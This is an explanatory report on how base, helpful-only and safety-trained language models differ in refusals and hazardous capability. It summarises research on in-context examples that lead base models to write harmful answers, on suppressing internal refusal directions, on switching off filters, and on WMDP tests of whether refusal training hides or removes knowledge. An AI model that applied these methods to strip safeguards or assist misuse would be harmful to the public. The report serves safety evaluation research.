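# Base models and helpful-only models: what they make possible for misuse, and what they reveal about capability

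## What base, helpful-only and safety-trained models are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Public assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have gone through several further rounds of training, partly to make them decline requests that could help someone do serious harm. Developers and researchers also work with versions of the same models without this refusal training. A *base model* is a language model after its first training on text, before any training to act as an assistant. A *helpful-only model* has been trained to follow instructions and comply with every request, but not to refuse harmful ones. A *safety-trained model* has been trained both to help and to refuse harmful requests, and is the usual form of a released assistant.

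Base and helpful-only models attract attention because expert help could do great damage in a few fields, chiefly cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and organised manipulation. Someone with access to such a model may get help that the released assistant would refuse to give. Testers can use the same model to find out how good that help would be.

### From raw text to assistant

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which already holds most of the knowledge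 that the finished assistant will use, including any hazardous material that the developer's data cleaning missed.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen dataset, which for an assistant means requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the developer's scoring system rewards some and penalises others. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a program that confirms a sum is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) describes using feedback from both people and AI systems to make the model "helpful, honest, and harmless".

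Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can combine it with other training by including examples of polite refusals in the fine-tuning data, or by scoring refusals of dangerous requests more highly during reinforcement learning. Its effect is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads what the user sends or what the model writes and blocks it if it looks harmful. Developers add filters when they build the finished product around the model, a stage that Bengio and colleagues call system integration. Unlike refusal training, a filter doesn't change the model's weights. Its owner can turn it off for one customer and leave it on for another. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves gets the refusal training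 but not the developer's filters.

Real models do not always fit these stages neatly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests safety measures that begin during pretraining, so a model can have some safety training before post-training starts. The term "helpful-only" is also used loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but later describes the helpful-only variant in one test as having "reduced harmlessness training". Readers of test results should keep in mind that a model labelled helpful-only may still have had some harmlessness training.

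### Two requests, three models

If a school's 834 music students make up two-thirds of all its students, how many students attend? A helpful-only model and a safety-trained model will both normally work through the steps and reach 1,251. There is nothing harmful in the question to refuse, so there is little reason for the two models to differ.

A base model has no fixed habit of answering questions. It continues the text in whatever way resembles its training data, so it may follow a school mathematics problem with a worked solution, a bare number, or another problem of the same type. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this lowers accuracy. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the open model Olmo-3-7B got 42% right as a base model and 75% after its developer applied reinforcement learning without fine-tuning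 it first.

Suppose a user asks for help testing a website for security weaknesses and does not mention who owns it. Security professionals routinely ask for this, but an attacker might too. The helpful-only model helps as well as it can. The base model is erratic and may produce a forum thread, some usable advice, a warning or a refusal, since its training text contains all of these. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models declined 48% of plainly harmful requests, against 90% for the chat versions, while both declined only 3% of harmless ones. Some of the base models' refusals may be copied from examples in their pretraining data. In the discussion under the post, Kissane and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that outsiders know little about what went into the pretraining of two of the newer models.

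The safety-trained model has to judge whether to help. Anthropic classes testing websites for vulnerabilities as sensitive but permitted, and it reports that Claude Opus 5 helped with 99.82% of benign and dual-use prompts in a test of coding tasks. On a matching set of 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, the same model refused 89%. The safety-trained and helpful-only models may well give much the same answer to the borderline request as it stands. Their answers diverge once the user reveals that the site belongs to someone else and that the aim is to break in.

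### What a refusal hides

When a model declines a request, an observer learns how it behaved but very little about what it could have done. The response depends on whether the model has the relevant knowledge, whether it can turn that knowledge into an answer a person could use (with the parts in order and few enough errors), and whether it is willing to answer. "Willing" here is shorthand for how often the model complies. Capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries, covers the first two. Refusal training acts on willingness, and whether it also damages capability has to be tested by experiment.

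Base models show why knowledge and usable answers need separate treatment. Wang and colleagues raised Olmo-3-7B's mathematics score from 42% to 78% by making a small change to the test conditions, without changing the model's weights. This matched the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model could already solve those problems but was unlikely to do so by default, so they distinguish "between what a model can do and what it is likely to do". They found no comparable gain for Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, and they note that more elaborate post-training may add abilities that the base model lacks. On safety-related prompts, similarly small changes moved the share of harmful responses from Olmo's base model between 0.2% and 42.4%, so a single compliance rate for a base model reflects the test set-up as much as the model.

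*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) separately measures whether a model produces harmful content, whether it refuses, whether it can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and whether it can explain what makes a request harmful. Some of the altered models in that study declined almost everything that touched on harm, including requests that only asked them to recognise it. The experimenters could not tell from these responses whether the abilities were intact or merely hidden behind what they call a "refusal gate". *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* makes a related distinction for everyday requests, grading replies as compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partial refusals or full refusals. A simple count of refusals would combine the first two grades, even though only the first kind of reply helps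 the user.

Test scores usually hide all this, because most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. The score is then a product:

score = share of questions attempted × accuracy on the questions attempted

Suppose a model attempts 10% of the questions on a hazardous topic and gets 80% of those right. It scores 8%, but so could a model that attempts every question and knows almost nothing. A score of zero could mean that the model refused every question or that it got every answer wrong. Multiple-choice tests can help distinguish refusal from ignorance. Guessing among four options earns about 25%, so a score near zero suggests refusal. When the model has to write out a plan or carry out a task, there is no such baseline from guessing, so a score near zero could mean either.

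Anthropic gives an example with real numbers in its July card. Its testers told models to run a social media influence campaign over several simulated weeks, on simulated platforms that banned accounts and limited posting, and scored the work out of 32. The safety-trained models refused. A tester who had only those models would have had four zeros to report. The helpful-only versions produced these median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level:

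| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression scenario | Polarisation scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The models differ, but all of them can do a good part of the task. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. No number of refusals could have supported this judgement, because it is about capability.

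Testers who cannot use a helpful-only model have other ways to help tell refusal from inability. One is to pick tasks that the model is already known to manage. In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it tested its cyber safeguards on tasks that somewhat older models could usually complete, so that a failure would mean a refusal or a block. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them and Fable 5 only 5%. Since Fable 5 is the stronger model, the drop has to come from its safeguards. Testers can also check the transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of using a second model to check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort.

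### Switching off the filters

A model tested "without safeguards" may still be trained to refuse, so it is not necessarily helpful-only. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights and therefore the same refusal training, but different filters. Fable 5 is for general use, and Anthropic surrounds it with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter fires, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually takes over the request. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and goes only to vetted partners. On a benchmark of software exploitation, Mythos 5 captured on average between 10 and 11 of the 16 available capability markers, while Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same benchmark, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on cyber tasks. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on these tasks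 therefore comes from the filters.

But Mythos 5 still has its refusal training. In the coding test described above, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards of a deployed product, it refused 90.25% of the malicious prompts. In a similar test where models could use a computer, it refused 85.71% of harmful tasks. In the June card's cyber results, and in the July card's tests of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, "without safeguards" means the fully trained model with its filters off. But the July card's definition of the helpful-only version also uses "safeguards" for refusal training. Testing a model with its filters off differs from testing a helpful-only model because the first model can still refuse. A high score with the filters off is good evidence of capability, since refusals cannot have lowered it much, but a low score may partly reflect refusals.

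### Who can obtain which model

Access to a model depends first on whether the developer releases the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets users send requests over the internet, so it can apply filters and cut off customers.

Base models are the easiest unrestricted models to obtain openly. The developers of Olmo and Qwen, among others, publish base weights alongside the finished assistants, and Olmo's developer has also released the training data. Companies that sell closed-weight assistants mostly keep their base models private.

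Developers normally keep their helpful-only models inside the company, though they occasionally give outside testers access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received early checkpoints of Mythos 5. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development and in non-public configurations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Such access depends on the developer's consent. eWeek reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so it could not test the model while safeguards could still be changed before launch.

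Anyone with the skill and some computing power can also modify an open-weight assistant so that it stops refusing, and people post these modified models for others to download. They behave much like helpful-only models, though they may not have been tested as carefully as a developer tests its own.

Malicious users and evaluators therefore rarely use the same model. For a malicious user, the important question is how much a base or modified model helps beyond what they could find without it. An evaluator wants to know how closely a helpful-only model's score matches the worst that someone could get out of the weights.

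## How base models respond to hazardous requests

In the early years of open-weight models, people commonly assumed that base models, despite having no refusal training, were hard to misuse because they followed instructions badly. Given a harmful request, a base model might repeat the question or produce a page of loosely related text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*. They reasoned that misuse requires a model that follows instructions accurately and also acts on malicious ones.

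### Three obstacles for a malicious user

Wang and colleagues name three obstacles to misusing a base model. The most familiar is that the model may not follow the instruction. It has learned to continue text, so it may repeat the question, add more questions, supply background, or answer in a form that few people would want. Its answers are also often poor, because it sometimes falls back on "I don't know" or a simplistic reply. Finally, it was unclear how general the danger was. A base model that wrote harmful text about one topic might fail on others, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

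All of these can change with the text the model receives. Suppose a page contains three questions about European capitals, each followed by a one-sentence answer in French, and then a fourth question. The model will most likely continue with a one-sentence answer in French, even though nobody asked for French or brevity. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

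Some researchers explain in-context learning as a kind of inference about what sort of document the model is continuing, and Wang and colleagues built on that account. In simplified form:

P(continuation | page) = Σ P(kind of document | page) × P(continuation | kind of document, page)

A base model's prediction sums over every kind of document that the prompt could come from. A bare question could come from an exam paper, a forum thread or a list of questions without answers, so the model spreads its probability over all of these and often continues unhelpfully. If the prompt contains several questions with full answers, most of the probability moves to documents in which another full answer comes next. Likewise, if the prompt already contains answers to harmful questions, a refusal becomes unlikely.

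### Base models compared with maliciously fine-tuned ones

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten models from 2023, five base models and their chat versions. The base models were Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights, written 7B, 13B and 70B), Baichuan2 7B and InternLM 7B. The test set had 240 malicious requests, 30 in each of eight categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and hate speech.

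Most earlier tests had only recorded whether a model refused. That is a poor measure for base models, which may neither refuse nor help, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- relevance, meaning how far the reply did what the malicious user wanted
- clarity
- factual accuracy
- depth, meaning how much evidence the reply gave
- technical detail

They averaged the five into a single risk score. Human reviewers approved 87.5% of the explanations that GPT-4 gave for its scores.

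For comparison, the team fine-tuned the chat versions on a small amount of harmful data. This is a form of malicious fine-tuning, in which an evaluator trains a model as an attacker would, to find out how harmful it could become.

| Model family | Base model, asked directly | Base model, with harmful examples in the context | Chat version after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
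| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

With examples in the context, every base model scored higher than its maliciously fine-tuned counterpart. The effect held across categories and languages. Llama 2 7B averaged above 3.9 in all eight categories, and the two smaller Llama models averaged above 3 in English, Chinese, German and French.

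When asked directly, the five base models scored between 3.05 and 3.93 for relevance, so they often stayed fairly close to the request. They scored much lower for technical detail, between 1.52 and 2.18. Examples raised the technical detail scores to between 2.87 and 3.52, a large improvement but still only the middle of the scale.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less decisive than it looks in the table. The fine-tuned models received bare requests, while the base models had examples of thorough answers to imitate, so part of the difference may be stylistic. GPT-4 also judged factual accuracy, and nobody tried out the advice. The eight categories cover ordinary crime and abuse, where much of the relevant information is easy to find. High scores there are weak evidence of whether a base model could help with a biological weapon, which would depend on much rarer knowledge.

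Wang and colleagues noted that newer and larger models needed separate tests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested three base models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 48% of them, Mistral-7B with 42% and Qwen-2.5-7B with 33%. These rates are not comparable with the 2024 risk scores, but they show that a base model can comply with a substantial share of harmful requests without further training. The protection that people attributed to base models depends heavily on how someone uses them, as it did with Olmo's base model, whose harmful responses rose and fell with small changes to the test conditions.

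### How much instruction-following comes from pretraining

The same mechanism can make a base model behave like a well-mannered assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduces URIAL, a method that puts a fixed 671-word text before every request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The text describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three example exchanges, including a considerate refusal of a harmful request.

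Lin and colleagues tested the method on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the responses to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the harmful ones on the same scale.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, asked directly | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |
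| Llama 2 70B base, asked directly | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base, with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 |

On these requests the base models with URIAL were slightly more helpful than the chat versions, and the larger one was almost as safe. When Lin and colleagues cut the text down to the description of a responsible assistant and a single example about renewable energy, Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 for safety. That example contains no refusal, so the safety must have come mostly from the description.

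Lin and colleagues also looked at where a base model and its chat version differ. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each word or word fragment, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat version's next choice. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. They disagreed mostly on words related to style and safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and more often near the start of an answer.

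The two models could behave very differently despite the 92.2% figure, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat version had already begun. On its own, it might have started differently and written something else entirely. A refusal and a compliant answer can differ from the first few words, so changes at a small share of positions can change the whole reply.

Wang and colleagues included URIAL's safety-minded examples in their tests on malicious requests, and the results show a weakness in the average risk score they used. The examples cut Llama 2 70B's relevance score to 1.22, close to the minimum, so the model hardly ever did what the malicious user wanted. Its average risk score was still 3.29, higher than the 3.13 for direct requests, because its replies scored 4.99 for both clarity and factual accuracy, and even a polite refusal can be clear and accurate. Relevance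 and technical detail are better measures of danger than the average.

Fine-tuning without instructions is another way to find out what pretraining contributes. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained four base models on answers alone, so the models never saw which answer belonged to which request. The models could still follow instructions afterwards. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B, on average over three training sets. Raters also compared Llama-3.1-8B trained this way with a conventionally trained version. Depending on the training set, they called 72% to 82% of the comparisons a tie and preferred the conventional version in 13% to 21%.

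An and colleagues then mixed between 100 and 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 answers, still without the requests. The resulting models refused harmful requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, and were no more likely to refuse harmless ones. The refusals explained which safety policy applied, so the training text partly indicated what to refuse. But the models still had to recognise new harmful requests, an ability they must have acquired in pretraining.

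An and colleagues suggest that models learn how questions and answers fit together from sources such as Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. This is plausible, but they used recent base models, whose pretraining text may already contain conversations with AI assistants. Their experiment can't rule out that the models learned it from those conversations instead.

### Base models that refuse

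If pretraining teaches a model how assistants answer questions, it may also teach the model that assistants sometimes refuse. The 48% refusal rate given earlier for base models comes from a 2024 test of three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful instructions. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase, such as an apology or "I cannot", so they probably missed some refusals.

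LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because its developer collected the web data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the instructions. The refusals were short and blunt, and in many the model said it didn't understand or couldn't help. The researchers called these "incompetent refusals". The chat model built on LLaMA 1 gave long, moralising explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base models, which came after ChatGPT, often refused in much the same words as a chat model.

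The discussion of these results also includes figures for Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt opened with a two-sentence description of a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant. This shows that changing the prompt alone can greatly change a base model's refusal rate, but it is not a sign of good judgement, because many of these refusals were also incompetent and Pythia often produced nonsense. The researchers had left the description out of their LLaMA 1 test to see what the model would do without such a hint.

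A description of an assistant can also have a strong effect after instruction training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers two cybersecurity models that had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction tuning. One passed 95% of a HarmBench safety test with its default system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. The other passed 93% with an adapted version of the same prompt. The baseline, a general-purpose assistant called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passed 62.75%.

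Differences in prompts may also help explain why studies of base models seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues remarked that base models rarely reject requests, and Lin and colleagues measured safety scores of only about 1.5 for base models asked directly. Both teams labelled the two parts of the exchange as a query and an answer, and neither mentioned an assistant. The 2024 refusal test used labels closer to those of a chat product. The models and requests also differed, so the labels probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

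Later measurements vary just as much from model to model. On another set of harmful requests, Yu and colleagues found refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%.

Knowing only that one model is "base" and another is "instruct" isn't enough to safely predict which will refuse more often. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the official instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. That test used different requests from those given to base models, so it doesn't prove that the assistant is more compliant than a base model.

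### Where the refusals come from

One explanation is that developers have pretrained models on chatbot conversations that people have posted on the web since late 2022. A model trained on this text would learn that AI assistants apologise and decline. The chat-like wording of the refusals from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 fits this explanation. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* recounts an incident from Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 that also fits. An early checkpoint of the model sometimes generated text that resembled the published transcripts from a research paper on AI behaviour, which suggests that public web text about AI systems can affect how later ones behave.

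However, leaked chatbot text can't explain the refusals from LLaMA 1 or Pythia. These probably come more from ordinary human writing. People on the internet often say they can't help or don't know how to do something, and the incompetent refusals sound much like this. The training data therefore contains many human refusals that a base model can imitate when it predicts a response to an alarming request.

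Developers also add instruction data to pretraining on purpose. The Qwen2 technical report describes mixing in "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. If those earlier models had been trained to refuse, the new base model could have learned refusals from their text, although the report does not establish that it did. According to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, developers typically introduce instruction data in the second and third phases of pretraining.

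The practice is common enough that one American developer now offers two kinds of base model. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes an ordinary base model trained on the full 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The company also released an earlier checkpoint, TrueBase, saved after 10 trillion tokens. Arcee AI states that TrueBase was trained without instruction data and was saved before the final stage of pretraining, in which the developer gradually reduces the size of the training updates. Comparing the two models' refusal rates would be a useful but imperfect test of the instruction-data explanation, because the ordinary base model was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens.

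Some developers design pretraining with safety in mind. Gemma 2's developer filtered the pretraining text to reduce unsafe content, which could make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely. Experiments confirm that changes to pretraining can have large effects. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that a standard base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts in a harmful way, compared with 11% for a model with safety measures built into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining and reported a fall from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and 1.01% with another. All of these measurements were taken before any fine-tuning. They don't show how much safety work went into pretraining any particular commercial model.

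Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. LLaMA 1 and Pythia were both trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release, yet LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests and Pythia refused 13%. Mistral-7B came out after ChatGPT and refused only 16% in the test by Yu and colleagues. If leaked chatbot text were the main cause in every model, newer models should refuse more consistently.

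The wording of the refusals is better evidence, as is some research on the models' internals. In the 2024 test, researchers identified an internal signal associated with refusal and strengthened it in the base models, which then refused more than 88% of harmful requests. The base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 seemed to use the same refusal mechanism, which suggests that chat training mainly reinforced something already present. The match was much weaker for LLaMA 1, possibly because its training data contained no ChatGPT conversations, but the researchers cautioned that LLaMA 1 was also a less capable model.

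Ordinary human refusals in the training data probably provide a starting point, while assistant conversations, instruction data and filtering probably make refusals in many newer models more fluent and sometimes more frequent. Outsiders usually cannot work out how much each contributes to a given model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. Their unusual behaviour on mathematics tests suggested that they had seen very similar problems in training, but outsiders could not prove the exact cause.

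### Refusals after training on mathematics

A 2026 study of helpful-only models tests more directly whether refusals come from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned several open base models on harmless mathematics conversations, which taught the models to respond to instructions without showing them harmful requests or how to handle them. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics as well, much as An and colleagues would have predicted. Some of them also often refused harmful requests.

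These models can't have learned what to refuse from the mathematics conversations. A likely explanation is that pretraining had already associated the role of an assistant with refusing, and that training on the conversations led the models to adopt that role. The result did not hold for every base model, which one would expect if their pretraining data contained different amounts of assistant text.

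A base model is not necessarily a cleaner starting point for a helpful-only model than a safety-trained one. Some base models still refuse harmful requests after being taught to follow instructions, even without refusal training. The same researchers also trained base models directly to comply with harmful requests. This often produced more emergent misalignment, meaning harmful attitudes and behaviour well outside the training topic, than the same training did in safety-trained models.

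### The base model as a reference

Many recent base models don't show what a system was like before anyone made it safe, though researchers often assume that base models do. This mistake can distort a test of dangerous capability in a predictable direction. The assumption is still roughly right for a model like Pythia, which has public training data and no deliberate instruction data, although even Pythia sometimes refuses.

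Suppose a base model and its safety-trained version both know enough to answer 80% of the questions on a hazardous topic. The base model refuses 35% of the questions and the safety-trained version refuses 90%. If each answers 80% of the remaining questions correctly, the base model scores 52% and the safety-trained version 8%. An evaluator who assumes that the base model never refuses will estimate the underlying ability at 52% instead of 80%. The evaluator will also conclude from the gap between the two scores that refusals lower the safety-trained version's score by 44 points, when they actually lower it by 72.

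A base model may also score lower because it misreads the task or gives a thin answer to a question it could have answered well. Evaluators can correct for some of these problems by counting refusals separately, trying several prompts and including examples of full answers in the prompt. They can also use a checkpoint from before the developer added instruction data, if one exists. Even with these corrections, a low score from a base model is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

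A base model's refusals also offer little protection against misuse, because they depend on the text around the request, which the user of an open-weight model controls completely. Wang and colleagues obtained their results without changing any weights. A high refusal rate in a base model reflects how the model tends to respond to one kind of prompt, and a malicious user can use another kind.

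## Whether refusal training removes ability or hides it

A safety-trained model refuses hazardous requests much more consistently than a base model does, but its refusals are no better as evidence of its ability. Under the removal hypothesis, refusal training has damaged the knowledge behind an answer, so the model would get the answer wrong even if it didn't refuse. Under the suppression hypothesis, the knowledge is still in the weights, and training has only made the model unlikely to use it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because someone who removes the refusals would get a model with the hazardous knowledge only if the suppression hypothesis is right.

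A model that refuses questions scores low whether refusal training removed its ability or only hid it, so the two hypotheses are hard to tell apart until the model attempts every question. If it could answer 80% of the questions on a four-option test before refusal training, it should score 80% again if the training only hid the ability, or 25%, the expected score from guessing, if the training removed it completely.

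A score in between is harder to interpret. Refusal training may have destroyed part of the knowledge, or the testers may have damaged it while stopping the refusals. A high score can also mislead if the testers taught the model the answers in the process. In a good experiment, the testers therefore add no hazardous information to the model, try more than one way of stopping the refusals, and check whether its answers to harmless questions have got worse.

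### Refusal as a signal inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers use the word "direction" for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies a particular behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports one direction in each of several chat models that was strong when the model refused and weak when it answered. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a standard set of 100 harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions.

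This result supports the view that refusal training hides ability rather than removing it. Weakening one internal pattern adds no facts about chemistry or computer security, so anything accurate that the model then writes must come from what it had already learned. But the experiment measured whether the model refused or gave unsafe replies, not whether those replies were accurate.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that refusal is concentrated in the first few words of a reply. Lin and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version fits this, since the two models disagreed more often near the start of an answer. Training that mainly changes how a reply begins would leave most of the model's knowledge intact.

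*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews evidence from 2025 that many different directions can each control refusal, rather than only one. It also reviews evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it. A model that no longer refuses a request may therefore still clearly represent it as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven groups of requests that models decline for different reasons. Some were harmful, some were too vague to answer, and some asked for things the model could not do. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for most pairs of groups had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests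 of every kind.

Weakening the refusal directions had more selective effects. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, but in several groups of vague or impossible requests, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50%. A safety refusal and an admission of inability can look alike, but they seem to depend on partly separate signals inside the model.

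Experiments that change a model's internals are better evidence of cause than experiments that only observe them, but they still leave room for error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, warns that an intervention of this kind can affect several features at once or change behaviour by an unintended route. The experiments show that a model can stop refusing and still write fluently, but they do not fully explain refusal.

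### An internal safety signal in 14 models

If safety training leaves a mark inside a model, the strength of that mark might predict how often the model complies. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested this on 14 open models: seven official assistants, two base models, and five versions that other people had edited or retrained to refuse less.

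Messenger showed each model 16 pairs of similar-sounding requests, one harmful and one harmless, and measured how far apart the two groups lay in its activations. The unit was the standard deviation, so a separation of 4 means that the two groups barely overlap. Each model then received 20 other harmful requests, and Messenger recorded how often it complied. Half of the models appear here:

| Model | Internal separation | Compliance rate |
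|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, official assistant | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b, edited to stop refusing | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official assistant | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained to stop refusing | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, edited to stop refusing | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, official assistant | 1.39 | 95% |

Across all 14 models, those with a clearer separation tended to comply less. The correlation was r = −0.546, so separation accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in compliance.

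The estimate is also imprecise. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up in about 4% of samples of this size (p = 0.043). A standard calculation from Messenger's figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.84 to −0.02, which ranges from a very strong relationship to almost none. When Messenger compared only the models' rankings, the correlation weakened to −0.423 and was no longer statistically significant. Nine of the 14 models are versions of Llama, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

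Two of the modified models lie far off the trend. The edited Gemma model and the retrained Llama model complied with nearly everything, yet their internal separation between harmful and harmless requests was almost the same as in the official assistants they came from. Leaving them out would strengthen the correlation to about −0.74, but they are the most informative cases in the set. Their results agree with the evidence in *Minionese* that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

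None of this directly tests the two hypotheses about hazardous knowledge, because Messenger did not measure what the models knew. The correlation also doesn't show that the separation causes refusals. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers can often read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Messenger also identified refusals by looking for common refusal phrases, so the compliance figures could include responses in which a base model rambled instead of answering.

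### Testing knowledge with WMDP

A direct test needs a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless questions whose answers indicate hazardous knowledge or skill. Researchers most often use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They cover background and closely related knowledge and leave out anything too sensitive to publish.

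WMDP is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, includes results for all 408 WMDP chemistry questions. It adds that score differences do not directly establish differences in practical ability to misuse chemistry.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP to test knowledge and refusal on the same questions. They gave the assistants Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question once with its four answer options and several times without them. The models refused a substantial share of the questions when they had no options, but almost always chose a letter when they had them.

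The two models chose the right letter about as often on questions they otherwise refused as on questions they never refused. Epifantsev and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the number of refusals and a correct choice. In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused. If refusal training had removed the knowledge needed to answer these questions, accuracy on them should have been lower.

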